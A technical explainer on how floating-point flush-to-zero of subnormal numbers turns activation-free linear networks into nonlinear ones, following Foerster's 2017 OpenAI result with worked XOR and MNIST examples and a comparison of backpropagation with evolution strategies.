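# Training linear networks to compute nonlinear functions through floating-point underflow

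## Linear networks and the float32 numbers nearest zero

A neural network without activation functions can, in theory, compute only a linear map of its inputs, however many layers it has. Jakob Foerster reported an exception in OpenAI's *Nonlinear computation in deep linear networks* (29 September 2017). Many computer systems replace extremely small numbers with zero, so a network whose internal values are small enough to be affected computes a nonlinear function. To find weights that exploit this effect, Foerster used evolution strategies, a training method that adds random noise to the weights and moves them towards the noisy copies that score well.

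### Why layers without activation functions collapse

A layer multiplies its list of input numbers x by a matrix of weights W and then adds a fixed list of numbers b, the bias. Each output of the layer is therefore a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. In most networks an activation function comes next: a nonlinear function applied to each number separately. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, is a common one; it turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the others alone. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators*, define a neural network as this alternation of weighted sums and activation functions, ending with a weighted sum. A linear network is what remains after someone deletes the activation functions. (Strictly, Wx + b is an affine map, and mathematicians keep "linear" for the case b = 0. The literature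 on these networks uses "linear" for both.)

Two layers with two units each are enough to show what the deletion costs. Let the layer nearest the input compute

h1 = x1 + 2·x2 + 1
h2 = x2

and let the next layer compute

y1 = h1 − h2
y2 = 2·h1 + h2 + 3.

Substituting the upper pair of equations into the lower pair gives

y1 = x1 + x2 + 1
y2 = 2·x1 + 5·x2 + 5,

which is a single layer. The input (3, 1) becomes (6, 1) after one layer and (5, 16) after two, and the merged layer gives (5, 16) directly. In matrix terms, the weight matrix with rows (1, −1) and (2, 1), multiplied by the one with rows (1, 2) and (0, 1), gives the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (2, 5). The general rule is

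W2(W1x + b1) + b2 = (W2W1)x + (W2b1 + b2),

and repeating it merges a stack of any depth into one layer.

The layers cannot be merged if there is a ReLU between them. Without the ReLU, the input (−4, 1) gives hidden values of (−1, 1) and an output of (−2, 2). With it, the hidden values become (0, 1) and the output becomes (−1, 4), so the merged formula no longer describes the network.

Theorists have studied deep linear networks for years despite this collapse because training them is a nonlinear problem. The output depends on products of weights from different layers, and learning shows long plateaus followed by sudden improvement. With the weights held fixed, though, the output is still an affine function of the input, at least in exact arithmetic. The merging rule relies on the distributive and associative laws, neither of which floating-point arithmetic satisfies exactly.

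### Two tests of linearity, and XOR

A function f is linear if f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y) for all inputs x and y (additivity), and f(c·x) = c·f(x) for every number c and input x (scaling).

A bias makes a function fail both tests for an uninteresting reason. The merged layer above sends (3, 1) to (5, 16) and sends the doubled input (6, 2) to (9, 27), where the scaling test demands (10, 32). The culprit is the constant f(0, 0) = (1, 5), which does not double. Subtract it from every output and the two results become (4, 11) and (8, 22), as they should. For networks with biases, then, the tests apply to f(x) − f(0). Additivity takes the form

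f(x + y) + f(0) = f(x) + f(y).

This identity is enough to rule out a very small function. XOR ("exclusive or") takes two bits and returns 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Put x = (0, 1) and y = (1, 0) into the identity, and any affine f must satisfy

f(0, 0) + f(1, 1) = f(0, 1) + f(1, 0).

For XOR, the left side is 0 + 0 = 0 and the right side is 1 + 1 = 2, so no affine map computes XOR. By the collapse argument, no linear network of any depth computes it in exact arithmetic either.

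A linear network cannot compute XOR even if its output only has to be above some threshold t when the answer is 1 and below t when the answer is 0. Its outputs for (0,0) and (1,1) would have to sum to less than 2t, and its outputs for (0,1) and (1,0) to more than 2t, but linearity makes the two sums equal. According to *The XOR Problem*, a university textbook chapter, XOR is the simplest Boolean function that a single-layer perceptron (one weighted sum followed by a threshold) cannot compute, and this observation helped cause a slump in neural-network research from about 1969 to 1986. A network with one nonlinear hidden layer can compute XOR. For example, one hidden unit can output 1 when x1 + x2 is at least 1, another can output 1 when x1 + x2 is at least 2, and the network can subtract the second from the first.

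Therefore, if a stack of weighted sums computes XOR, some operation in the stack does not match its algebraic definition.

### The float32 format

Most neural-network code in 2017 stored its numbers as float32, the 32-bit format of the IEEE 754 standard for computer arithmetic. One bit holds the sign, eight bits hold an exponent field e, and 23 bits hold a fraction f. For e from 1 to 254 the size of the number is

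1.f × 2^(e − 127),

where 1.f is a binary number that is at least 1 and less than 2. Its leading 1 is always there, so the format does not store it, and 23 stored bits give 24 bits of precision. Numbers of this kind are normal numbers. The smallest positive one has e = 1 and a fraction of all zeros, which makes it 2^-126, or about 1.18 × 10^-38.

The format reserves e = 255 for infinities and the results of invalid operations. When e = 0, the leading digit becomes 0 and the size of the number is 0.f × 2^-126. A fraction of all zeros then represents zero. Any other fraction gives a subnormal number ("denormal" in older texts), the smallest of which is 2^-23 × 2^-126 = 2^-149, about 1.4 × 10^-45.

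Between any power of two and the next, float32 has 2^23 evenly spaced values. The spacing is thus 2^-23 just above 1, and it halves each time the numbers drop past a power of two. The halving stops at 2^-126. Just above that point neighbouring numbers are 2^-149 apart, and the subnormal numbers carry the same spacing all the way down to zero. Switching them off changes one gap in the whole format:

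| Starting from | Gap to the next number up, with subnormals | The same gap, without subnormals |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2^-149 ≈ 1.4 × 10^-45 | 2^-126 ≈ 1.2 × 10^-38 |
| 2^-126 | 2^-149 ≈ 1.4 × 10^-45 | unchanged |
| 1 | 2^-23 ≈ 1.2 × 10^-7 | unchanged |
| 10^20 | 2^43 ≈ 8.8 × 10^12 | unchanged |

Without subnormals, the gap between zero and the smallest positive normal number is 2^23 (8,388,608) times the gap between that number and the next. Foerster mistakenly gives the factor as 2^20, but the error doesn't affect the argument.

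### Rounding, gradual underflow and flush to zero

The 2017 result depends on keeping apart three things that a computer can do to a number it cannot store exactly.

Rounding happens everywhere on the number line, because the exact sum or product of two float32 numbers usually needs more than 24 bits and the hardware returns the nearest float32 number. Hwang and colleagues define floating-point addition of x and y as the exact sum x + y followed by rounding, with ties going to the neighbour whose last bit is 0. The error is at most half the gap between neighbouring float32 numbers at that point. For normal numbers, it is never more than about 6 parts in 100 million of the result.

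Underflow begins when a result is too small to be a normal number. The IEEE standard prescribes gradual underflow, in which the hardware returns the nearest subnormal number. Subnormals have fewer significant bits than normal numbers, down to a single bit at 2^-149, so the relative error grows as results shrink, but the absolute error does not. Oracle's *Underflow* (2016) explains that gradual underflow never loses more accuracy than ordinary rounding can, and that additions and subtractions with very small results are exact.

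Flush to zero is a cruder alternative to gradual underflow. The hardware replaces every result strictly between −2^-126 and 2^-126 with zero, even a number like 0.9 × 2^-126, which is much closer to 2^-126 than to zero. The worst possible error is about 2^24 (nearly 17 million) times larger than with gradual underflow, which rounds results in this range with an error of at most 2^-150.

Numerical analysts have long regarded flush to zero as a defect. Demmel's *Underflow and the Reliability of Numerical Software* compared it, under the name "store zero", with gradual underflow on tasks ranging from solving linear equations to finding the roots of polynomials. With gradual underflow, many algorithms written without regard to underflow gave results as good as rounding alone would allow, so long as the data were normal numbers. With flush to zero, the data had to be larger by a factor of 2^23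 for the same assurance, which in float32 raises the safe limit from about 10^-38 to about 10^-31. Flushing also breaks the rule that x − y is zero only when x equals y. For example, 1.5 × 2^-126 and 2^-126 differ by 0.5 × 2^-126, but the hardware returns zero when it subtracts them. Demmel warned that such failures lead to "strange and elusive bugs".

Flush to zero is a defect for numerical analysis, but it supplies the nonlinearity that a linear network lacks. It either leaves a value unchanged or replaces it with zero, depending on the value's size, and with suitable rescaling this on-off behaviour can serve as an activation function. Gradual underflow has no comparable effect at the same scale, because around 2^-126 it changes values by less than one part in ten million. It does produce coarse steps near 2^-149, where 0.4 × 2^-149 rounds to zero and 0.6 × 2^-149 rounds up to 2^-149, but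 a network would need values about eight million times smaller to reach them.

### Why systems flush at all

The reason for flushing subnormal numbers to zero is speed. Many processors handle normal numbers in fast circuits and pass subnormal ones to slower routines. According to Intel's *Subnormal Numbers* (2025), a subnormal computation can take up to hundreds of clock cycles, and flushing is one of the remedies. In *Quantifying the Interference Caused by Subnormal Floating-Point Values*, Dooley and Kale (2006) ran a small benchmark on the common processor designs of the time and found that subnormal numbers slowed all of them down. Oracle notes that flushing was already the default on most mainframes before IEEE 754.

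Compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions, often determine whether subnormals are flushed to zero without the programmer noticing. Intel's C++ compiler turns flushing on at every optimization level except the lowest, and Intel's *ftz, Qftz* (2026) classes the setting as a performance option. The setting controls two switches. FTZ (flush to zero) replaces subnormal results with zero, while DAZ (denormals are zero) treats subnormal inputs as zero before an operation starts. NVIDIA's compiler for graphics processors keeps subnormals by default and flushes them in a "fast mode" that the programmer has to request. According to Foerster, Google's machine-learning library TensorFlow compiled its own operations with flushing on but used NVIDIA's cuBLAS library, which kept subnormals, for matrix multiplications. The flushing in the 2017 network therefore took place in the simple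 operations around the matrix multiplications.

Hardware has since moved towards keeping subnormals, mainly because number formats have shrunk. The 16-bit format FP16 has only five exponent bits, so its smallest normal number is 2^-14, about 0.00006, and values of that size are common in training. The 16-bit matrix instructions on AMD's MI200 generation of processors flush subnormals, and PyTorch's *Numerical accuracy* (2021) warns that some models trained in FP16 may therefore fail to converge. PyTorch, a machine-learning library, works around the problem by default when it computes gradients. *Novel Aspects of IEEE SA P3109 Arithmetic Formats for Machine Learning* (2026) reports that every known implementation of 8-bit formats includes subnormals. *Generalized Methodology for Determining Numerical Features of Hardware Floating-Point Matrix Multipliers* (2025) reports tests in which the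 matrix units of two consumer NVIDIA cards also accepted and returned subnormals.

Measurements in *Apple Neural Engine* (2026) show that Apple's M1-generation accelerator still returns zero when it adds two subnormal numbers inside a matrix multiplication, even when the format can represent their sum. The same weights can therefore compute a nonlinear function on one machine and an almost perfectly linear one on another.

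### Order of addition and linearity are different matters

Foerster illustrates how oddly arithmetic behaves near zero by adding a = 2.5m, b = −1.6m and c = m, where m = 2^-126. With flushing on, a + b = 0.9m becomes zero, so (a + b) + c is m. Adding b and c first gives −0.6m, which also becomes zero, so the total is 2.5m. The exact answer is 1.9m. Foerster concludes that addition "has become nonlinear" at this scale.

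The conclusion is right, but the example instead shows that floating-point addition is not associative, meaning that the result depends on the order in which the terms are added. This is true at every scale. NVIDIA gives an example without subnormals, in which adding three numbers close to 2, 1 and 8 in two different orders produces sums that differ in the last bit, by about one part in ten million. PyTorch cites the same property as a reason it cannot promise bit-for-bit identical results for mathematically identical calculations.

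Associativity concerns whether programs that add in different orders agree on the same inputs, while linearity concerns how one program behaves across different inputs. If the order of addition is fixed, as Hwang and colleagues do by adding terms strictly from left to right, a network computes one definite function. The tests given earlier are still needed to determine whether that function is affine.

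With a small change, Foerster's numbers can be used to test whether the computation is affine. The input is a, the constants are b = −1.6m and c = m, and the sum is always computed as (a + b) + c. In exact arithmetic the output is a − 0.6m, so equal steps in the input produce equal steps in the output. With flushing on, the inputs 1.5m, 2.5m and 3.5m give intermediate sums of −0.1m, 0.9m and 1.9m. The hardware sets the first two sums to zero, so the outputs are m, m and 2.9m. The input rises by m each time, but the output stays the same and then rises by 1.9m, which no affine function can do.

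The other example in Foerster's post concerns the distributive law, one of the two laws behind the merging of layers. With a = 0.4m, b = 0.5m and c = 1/m, (a + b) × c is 0 but a × c + b × c is 0.9. Because a and b are subnormal, the results differ only on a machine that flushes subnormal results to zero but accepts subnormal inputs. If DAZ is also on, both expressions are zero. With a = 1.5m and b = −m, which are normal numbers, the results differ even with DAZ on. The sum a + b = 0.5m is flushed to zero, so (a + b) × c is 0, while a × c + b × c is 1.5 − 1 = 0.5.

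## How flushing small numbers to zero acts as an activation function

The network that Foerster published for OpenAI classifies images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The first layer turns an image's 28 × 28 = 784 pixels into 512 values, the second turns those into another 512, and the third produces a score for each of the ten digits. The digit with the highest score is the network's answer. The three layers have 669,706 weights and biases in total and no activation function.

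### The published code

Let s stand for the constant 2^125, about 4.3 × 10^37. The function that computes the scores has three lines:

h1 = (x·W1 + b1) / s
h2 = h1·W2 + b2/s
o = (h2·W3 + b3/s)·s

(The code puts the input to the left of the weight matrix, so x·W1 is the same kind of weighted sum as Wx.) The first line computes an ordinary layer and divides every value by s. The second and third lines work on the shrunken values and shrink their biases to match. At the end, the code multiplies by s to bring the ten scores back to a normal size.

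In exact arithmetic the factor s cancels, which leaves

o = x·W1W2W3 + b1·W2W3 + b2·W3 + b3.

This is an affine map, which could be computed without the division and multiplication. Their purpose is to bring the hidden values down to about 10^-38, where flushing happens. Dividing by a power of two changes only the exponent of a float32 number, so it causes no rounding as long as the result is a normal number.

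### Deriving the threshold function

Take a single first-layer value z, before the division. The machine computes z/2^125 and replaces the result with zero if it is smaller in size than 2^-126. That happens when |z| is less than 2^-126 × 2^125 = 1/2. Any larger z passes through unharmed as z/2^125. Back at the ordinary scale, the division has turned z into

H(z) = z if |z| is at least 1/2,
H(z) = 0 otherwise.

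This is the hard threshold function. Its graph is the line y = z, except that it is flat at zero from −1/2 to 1/2 and jumps by 1/2 at each end of that interval. The function is not additive, because H(0.3) + H(0.3) is 0 while H(0.6) is 0.6.

The exponent in s determines the cutoff. Dividing by 2^120 would put it at 1/64, and dividing by 2^126 would put it at 1.

The later layers need more care, because different software carries out different steps. Write a1 = s·h1 and a2 = s·h2 for the hidden values at the ordinary scale. The second line of the code begins with a matrix product, which NVIDIA's cuBLAS library computes with subnormals intact, so small sums survive it. TensorFlow's own operations do the rest, and they flush. Dividing the bias by s turns b2 into H(b2), for the same reason that it turned z into H(z). The addition then treats any subnormal input as zero, adds, and flushes the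 result if that is subnormal. The third line repeats the pattern. The network that the machine actually runs is therefore

a1 = H(x·W1 + b1)
a2 = H(H(a1·W2) + H(b2))
o = H(H(a2·W3) + H(b3)),

where H acts on each entry of a list separately. The final multiplication by s adds nothing further, since every value that reaches it is either zero or normal.

Foerster's code starts all biases at zero, but adding them still matters because the addition applies the nonlinearity in the second and third layers. Without b2, the output of one cuBLAS product would feed straight into the next, and the last two layers would act as one, apart from rounding.

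The formulas also show that a bias in the second or third layer has no effect until its size reaches 1/2. Suppose the weighted sum arriving at a second-layer unit is 0.8. With a bias of −0.4, exact arithmetic would give 0.4, but the machine returns 0.8 because it has already flushed the bias to zero. A bias of −0.5 is not flushed, so the sum is 0.3, which the machine then flushes to zero. The output therefore jumps from 0.8 to 0 when the bias reaches −0.5.

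The code adds the first-layer bias b1 at the ordinary scale, before it divides, so a unit computes H(w·x + b) and even a small b shifts the flat stretch along the input. Only the first layer can place its thresholds this finely. Each of the network's ten output scores is either exactly 0 or at least 1/2 in absolute value.

### Do the operations flush their inputs as well?

The inner H's in the formulas for a2 and o depend on the assumption that a flushing addition treats subnormal inputs as zero, as well as setting subnormal results to zero. If it flushed only results, the second layer would compute H(a1·W2 + H(b2)). The two versions agree whenever the bias is smaller than 1/2, as every bias is at the start of training. They differ when the bias is large and the sum a1·W2 is small. For example, with a sum of 0.3 and a bias of 0.6, flushing inputs gives 0.6, while flushing only results gives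 0.9.

For graphics processors (GPUs), the documentation and build files confirm Foerster's remark about how Google compiled TensorFlow. In PTX, the low-level instruction language for NVIDIA's GPUs, float32 instructions can carry the suffix ".ftz". According to NVIDIA's manual, an addition, multiplication or division with that suffix flushes "subnormal inputs and results to sign-preserving zero". (A flushed negative number becomes −0, which counts as equal to 0.) TensorFlow's build file passes the option "ftz=true" to NVIDIA's compiler for all the library's GPU kernels, the routines that run on the graphics processor, and an equivalent option when the build uses the Clang compiler instead. The option does not affect cuBLAS, which NVIDIA supplies already compiled. The evidence that cuBLAS kept subnormals is the post itself, and the claim is consistent with NVIDIA's default of keeping them.

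The assumption also holds on ordinary processors when TensorFlow's flushing mode is active. In the TensorFlow source code, that mode turns on both FTZ, which replaces subnormal results with zero, and DAZ, which treats subnormal inputs as zero.

### How many units start at zero

H matters only if a fair share of the values fall near or below 1/2, and the initial weights determine that share. Foerster's code draws each weight from a normal distribution with variance 2/n, where n is the number of inputs to the layer. This is the usual choice for ReLU networks, where the factor of 2 compensates for the half of the values that ReLU sets to zero.

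The published code doesn't include the loading of the images. If the pixels run from 0 to 1, as is common, MNIST pixels have a mean of 0.131 and a standard deviation of 0.308, so the average squared pixel is

0.131² + 0.308² ≈ 0.112.

Each first-layer value is a sum of 784 pixels, each multiplied by a random weight of variance 2/784. The mean squared pixel value is 0.112, so the sum has variance 784 × (2/784) × 0.112 ≈ 0.224 and a standard deviation of about 0.47. The cutoff of 1/2 is therefore 1.06 standard deviations from zero. About 71% of a normal distribution lies within that range, so before training, roughly seven in ten first-layer units output zero on a typical image.

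The same calculation carries through the network. H removes many values but only the small ones, so it takes away just 23% of the average squared value, and the factor 2 in the weights more than makes up for the loss. Values grow slightly from layer to layer as a result, and fewer of them fall below the cutoff:

| Values | Standard deviation before flushing | Share that H sets to zero |
|---|---|---|
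| First hidden layer | 0.47 | 71% |
| Second hidden layer | 0.59 | 60% |
| Ten scores | 0.78 | 48% |

These figures are for an average image. Flushing zeroes about 86% of the first-layer values for a thin digit whose mean squared pixel value is half the average, and about 54% for a bold digit whose mean squared pixel value is twice the average.

Fitting the best straight line to H over the distribution of first-layer values shows how nonlinear flushing makes the untrained network. The line has a slope of 0.77 and leaves 23% of the variance of H(z) unexplained, compared with 27% for ReLU. By this measure, the flushed layer starts out almost as nonlinear as a ReLU layer.

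ReLU's 27% figure stays the same at any input scale, because ReLU bends at zero and doubling its input doubles its output. H has a fixed cutoff, so its effect depends on the scale of its input. If the pixels ran from 0 to 255 with the same weights, first-layer values would have a standard deviation of about 120, H would set only about 0.3% of them to zero, and the untrained network would be nearly affine. The choice of s also changes this fraction. With pixels from 0 to 1, dividing by 2^120 would zero under 3% of first-layer values, and dividing by 2^126 would zero about 97%.

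### XOR with two flushed units

Two hidden units are enough to compute XOR, which no affine map can do. Let

a = H(x1 + x2)
b = H(0.4·x1 + 0.4·x2)

and let the output be a − 2.5b. On paper, without the H's, the second unit is always 0.4 times the first, so the output is (x1 + x2) − 2.5 × 0.4 × (x1 + x2) = 0 for every input. The weights describe a network that does nothing. With flushing, the outputs are those of XOR:

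| x1 | x2 | x1 + x2 | a | 0.4·x1 + 0.4·x2 | b | a − 2.5b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |

The unit a counts the inputs that are on. The unit b is zero when only one input is on, but when both are on it is nonzero and cancels the count. Any weight w from 1/4 up to but not including 1/2 would work in place of 0.4, provided the output subtracts b/w, because one active input must fall below the cutoff and two together must reach it.

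In the machine, all of this happens around 10^-38. Dividing by 2^125 turns 1 into 2^-125, which is 2m if m again stands for the smallest normal number, 2^-126. The same three cases then look like this:

| Inputs | First unit | Second unit before flushing | Second unit after flushing | First − 2.5 × second | Times 2^125 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) or (1, 0) | 2m | 0.8m | 0 | 2m | 1 |
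| (1, 1) | 4m | 1.6m | 1.6m | 0 | 0 |

The nonlinearity appears in the middle row, where the hardware flushes 0.8m to zero because it is about 9.4 × 10^-39, slightly below the smallest normal number of 1.18 × 10^-38. If the hardware kept this value, 2.5 × 0.8m would cancel the 2m and the output would be zero to within one part in ten million. Float32 cannot represent 0.4 exactly, but the rounding changes none of the outputs in the last column.

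Foerster's code can implement this small network without modification. The later bias additions apply H again, but H leaves 0 and 1 unchanged, and a third layer with a weight of 1 outputs the answer unaltered.

### Why the 2017 network needed mixed settings

XOR with these weights would still work if the matrix products also flushed small numbers to zero, because every number that enters or leaves them is zero or normal. In the MNIST network at the start of training, however, each second-layer unit adds up 512 terms, each a first-layer value times a weight. First-layer values that survive the cutoff are typically about 0.7, and second-layer weights have a standard deviation of 1/16, so a typical term is around 0.04 at the ordinary scale, far below the cutoff of 0.5. Flushing inside the matrix products would therefore set typical terms to zero, even though their sum can be large enough to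 survive.

A GPU usually computes such a sum with fused multiply-add instructions, which multiply two numbers, add the product to a running total and round once. According to NVIDIA's manual, the flushing version of this instruction flushes the total after each step. The total would start at 0, rise to 0.04, be flushed back to 0, and repeat this through all 512 terms. It could stay nonzero only if a single term reached 1/2. For an average image, the chance that any of the layer's 262,144 terms does so is a fraction of one per cent. The second layer would therefore output zeros whatever the image, and so would the third.

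When the matrix products keep subnormals, flushing happens once, on the finished sum, rather than on the individual terms. Conventional networks likewise apply the activation function after the weighted sum. Foerster's network worked this way by accident, because its program used two libraries with different settings for subnormals.

There are four combinations in all, assuming float32 throughout and the published initial weights:

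| Matrix products | Other operations | Untrained MNIST network |
|---|---|---|
| keep subnormals | flush | H acts in every layer (the 2017 setting) |
| flush | flush | all ten scores are zero |
| keep subnormals | keep subnormals | affine, apart from tiny rounding errors |
| flush | keep subnormals | all ten scores are zero |

In the third combination, the nonlinearity vanishes at this scale because gradual underflow leaves an error of at most 2^-25, or about 3 × 10^-8, in any one result after multiplication by s. To use the coarser steps near 2^-149, with 2^-149 standing for 1/2, the code would have to divide by 2^148. The largest float32 value is just under 2^128, so this would take two divisions. The problem with small terms would also return, because the matrix products would round their running totals to multiples of 1/2 and lose almost every term of 0.04.

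The processor also matters. On NVIDIA's GPUs, each instruction either has the flushing suffix or lacks it, so one program can easily contain both kinds. On CPUs, flushing is a mode. Intel's compiler documentation describes an option that sets it for the whole process, including threads started later, so matrix products in those threads flush too. A direct copy of the 2017 code on a CPU would probably match the second or third row of the table, depending on the mode, and would not behave like the original in either case.

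### The post's arithmetic under these settings

The same mixture of settings explains an oddity in the two examples that OpenAI's post uses to introduce the effect. The example about the order of addition works without the mixture. Its three starting numbers are all normal, so an addition that flushes its inputs gives the same answers as one that flushes only its results.

The distributive law example starts from two subnormal numbers. Its published answers, 0 and 0.9, require addition that flushes to zero and multiplication that accepts subnormal inputs. TensorFlow's GPU operations alone could not produce both answers, because their multiplication also flushes subnormal inputs. TensorFlow's addition combined with cuBLAS's multiplication does produce them. The example is therefore accurate for the combination of software in Foerster's network, but the post presents it as a general fact about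 float32.

### Subnormals on other chips and in current software

NVIDIA's GPUs now keep subnormals by default, but the first programmable generation, labeled "sm_1x" in NVIDIA's manual, flushed them to zero in every float32 addition and multiplication, and programmers could not turn this off. A cuBLAS product on those chips would also have flushed subnormals, which would have reduced the untrained MNIST network's output to zero. NVIDIA's *Floating-Point Computation*, part of the current programming guide, recommends leaving flushing off so that results are portable between machines.

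A later version of the TensorFlow build file still compiles GPU kernels with "ftz=true". Code that runs these kernels before or after a matrix product will therefore still apply H if its values are small enough, even if the product itself keeps subnormals.

The compiler option doesn't affect float32 atomic additions, which GPU programs often use to let many threads add numbers into one memory location without overwriting one another's results. According to NVIDIA, these additions always flush in global memory, which the whole GPU can reach, but never in shared memory, a small fast store that belongs to one group of threads. Even with the same compiler option, two routines meant to compute the same sum could therefore differ near 10^-38 because they collect their results in different kinds of memory.

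Moving Foerster's network to float64, the 64-bit format, on a GPU would remove the nonlinearity. The network's values would be far above float64's smallest normal number, 2^-1022, and even if they weren't, NVIDIA's flushing option has no effect on float64.

Whether AMD's GPUs flush float32 subnormals by default depends on the chip. Chips without a fast fused multiply-add, such as gfx803, do so, according to a note in Debian's *flush-denormals.cu*, a test file for the Clang compiler. All the AMD GPUs that the note covers keep subnormals in the 16-bit and 64-bit formats.

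AMD's MI200 generation reverses the 2017 arrangement. Its matrix instructions flush subnormals in the 16-bit formats FP16 and BF16 but keep them in float32 and float64, according to PyTorch's documentation. Only matrix products and convolutions (sliding weighted sums, common in image networks) use the affected instructions, so PyTorch's other operations are unaffected.

A stack of layers without activation functions could in principle be nonlinear on such a chip too, because the chip would flush small values to zero as they entered the next matrix product. In BF16 the cutoff would be the same as in float32, because both formats have the same smallest normal number. In FP16 that number is 2^-14, so dividing by 2^13, or 8,192, would put the cutoff at 1/2. The flush would then affect hidden values of around 0.0001, about 34 orders of magnitude larger than those in Foerster's network.

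## Why evolution strategies can use the effect and ordinary gradients miss it

Training a network means repeatedly making small changes to its weights that should improve its score. Nearly all deep learning computes these changes by backpropagation, which combines the derivatives of the operations in the program. Evolution strategies (ES) instead use only the scores of randomly altered copies of the network. Foerster wrote for OpenAI that differentiation libraries are "blind" to the nonlinearity near zero, so using backpropagation to train a network to exploit it would be "difficult or impossible". The libraries do ignore flushing, but that doesn't prove backpropagation cannot train the network, because the gradients it computes still depend on flushed values.

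### Backpropagation on the flushed network

Backpropagation runs the network forward and stores the intermediate values. It then works backwards from the loss, a number that measures the network's error, and multiplies together the derivatives of successive operations. The library uses a fixed derivative rule for each operation, such as 1/s for division by s and s for multiplication by s. Neither of these rules accounts for rounding or flushing. In *Floating-Point Networks with Automatic Differentiation Can Represent Almost All Floating-Point Functions*, Park, Park and Hwang (2026) therefore describe such a gradient as the output of a procedure, not the derivative of a real-valued function.

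In Foerster's network, a value z is divided by s, possibly flushed to zero, and later multiplied by s. The library calculates the slope as 1/s times s, which is 1 for every z. The true slope of H is 1 when |z| is above 1/2 and 0 when |z| is below 1/2. H has no slope at the two jumps, where z is −1/2 or 1/2.

For the whole network, let g be the row of ten derivatives of the loss with respect to the scores, and let ᵀ mark a matrix with its rows and columns swapped. For a single image, the library computes

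gradient for W3 = a2ᵀ·g
gradient for W2 = a1ᵀ·(g·W3ᵀ)
gradient for W1 = xᵀ·(g·W3ᵀ·W2ᵀ).

These are the standard formulas for a linear network, but a1, a2 and g come from the machine's forward pass, including its flushed zeros. Flushing therefore affects the stored values used in the gradient but not the slopes. A correct local derivative would also multiply the backward signal by zero at every unit whose value the machine flushed. Before training, the machine flushes the values of about seven in ten first-layer units on a typical image, and backpropagation treats all of these units as responsive.

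The backward pass, by contrast, works near the top of the float32 range. Its values are about 2^125 times their ordinary size until it reaches the division by s in the first line of the code, and the largest float32 value is just below 2^128. That leaves room for a factor of 8, which is enough for the usual classification loss with the published initial weights.

A second-layer bias smaller than 1/2 has no effect on the output, so its true derivative is zero. Backpropagation generally gives it a nonzero derivative, so gradient descent may move it for many steps before the bias affects the output.

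The standard guarantees for backpropagation don't cover this case. *On the Correctness of Automatic Differentiation for Neural Networks with Machine-Representable Parameters* (Lee, Park and Aiken, 2023) proves that if every layer has its own biases, backpropagation returns the true derivative wherever one exists. The proof requires activation functions to be continuous, and the library's derivative rule for each one to match its true derivative wherever that exists. H breaks both conditions. With H, the computed slope is wrong across a whole interval, while a typical failure in the paper occurs at one point. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x, but common libraries give it a slope of 0 at x = 0.

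Park and colleagues show that a gradient computed in floating point can be unrelated to the function the network computes. They construct seven-layer networks with ordinary activation functions that compute almost any chosen function while backpropagation returns almost any chosen gradient, such as zero for every input. This proves that such networks exist, but training would be unlikely to produce them because they contain a separate part for each possible input.

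### The ES algorithm

Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, described OpenAI's version of ES six months before Foerster's post. It works as follows:

1. Choose starting weights θ, a noise size σ and a step size η.
2. Draw n noise vectors ε1, …, εn. Each contains one independent number per weight, from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.
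3. Run the network with weights θ + σεi for each i, and record its score Fi. For a classifier, the score can be minus the loss.
4. Replace θ with θ + η·(F1ε1 + … + Fnεn)/(nσ).
5. Return to step 2.

Step 4 moves the weights towards the noise vectors that scored well. Salimans and colleagues also draw the noise in mirrored pairs, ε and −ε, so any constant term in the score cancels. They replace the raw scores with ranks to limit the influence of outliers.

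As n grows, the sum in step 4 approaches

(1/σ)·E[F(θ + σε)·ε],

where E stands for the average over the noise. This is the exact gradient of a blurred score, J(θ) = E[F(θ + σε)], which is the average score of all the noisy copies around θ.

J is smooth even if F has jumps. With a single weight, J(θ) is the integral of F(u)·p(u − θ) over all u, where p is the normal density with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Changing θ shifts p but not F, so only p needs to be differentiated. The derivative of p(u − θ) with respect to θ is p(u − θ)·(u − θ)/σ². Since u = θ + σε, the factor (u − θ)/σ² equals ε/σ, which gives the formula above.

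ES therefore needs no derivative rule for any operation in the network. Its scores come from running the program, so they reflect how the hardware handles very small numbers.

### A value near the cutoff

Suppose a network has one weight, w = 0.4, and its score is H(w). The true slope is 0 because H is flat there, but backpropagation gives 1.

ES with σ = 0.1 gives about 1.37, which is the sum of two parts. A noisy copy reaches the sloped part of H if 0.4 + 0.1ε is at least 0.5, so ε must be at least 1. This happens with probability 0.16, and those copies contribute a slope of 1 each, or 0.16 on average. The rest comes from the jump. Its height is 1/2, and the density of noisy copies at the cutoff is 0.242/0.1 = 2.42, so it contributes 1.21. (The other jump, at −1/2, is nine standard deviations away and adds practically nothing.)

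Averaging over noise does not capture the jump by itself. A program that averaged the true slope of H at each noisy copy would get 0.16. *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* (Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2022) studies this problem in simulations of physical contact. It proves that estimates based on scores alone remain correct on average when the score has jumps, while averages of exact derivatives are guaranteed to be correct only under continuity conditions. In its simplest example, a step from 0 to 1, every sampled derivative is zero, so their average and spread are both zero and nothing in the samples reveals the error.

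The noise size determines what ES can detect:

| σ | Sloped part | Jumps | ES slope at w = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 1.21 | 1.37 |
| 0.2 | 0.31 | 0.88 | 1.19 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.33 | 0.98 |

With very little noise, almost no copy reaches the threshold, and ES returns the true local slope of 0. As the noise becomes large, the ES slope approaches 1, the same value backpropagation gives, because H never differs from the line y = z by more than 1/2 and averaging over a wide enough range makes that difference negligible. The threshold affects the ES slope most when the noise is about as large as the distance to the threshold.

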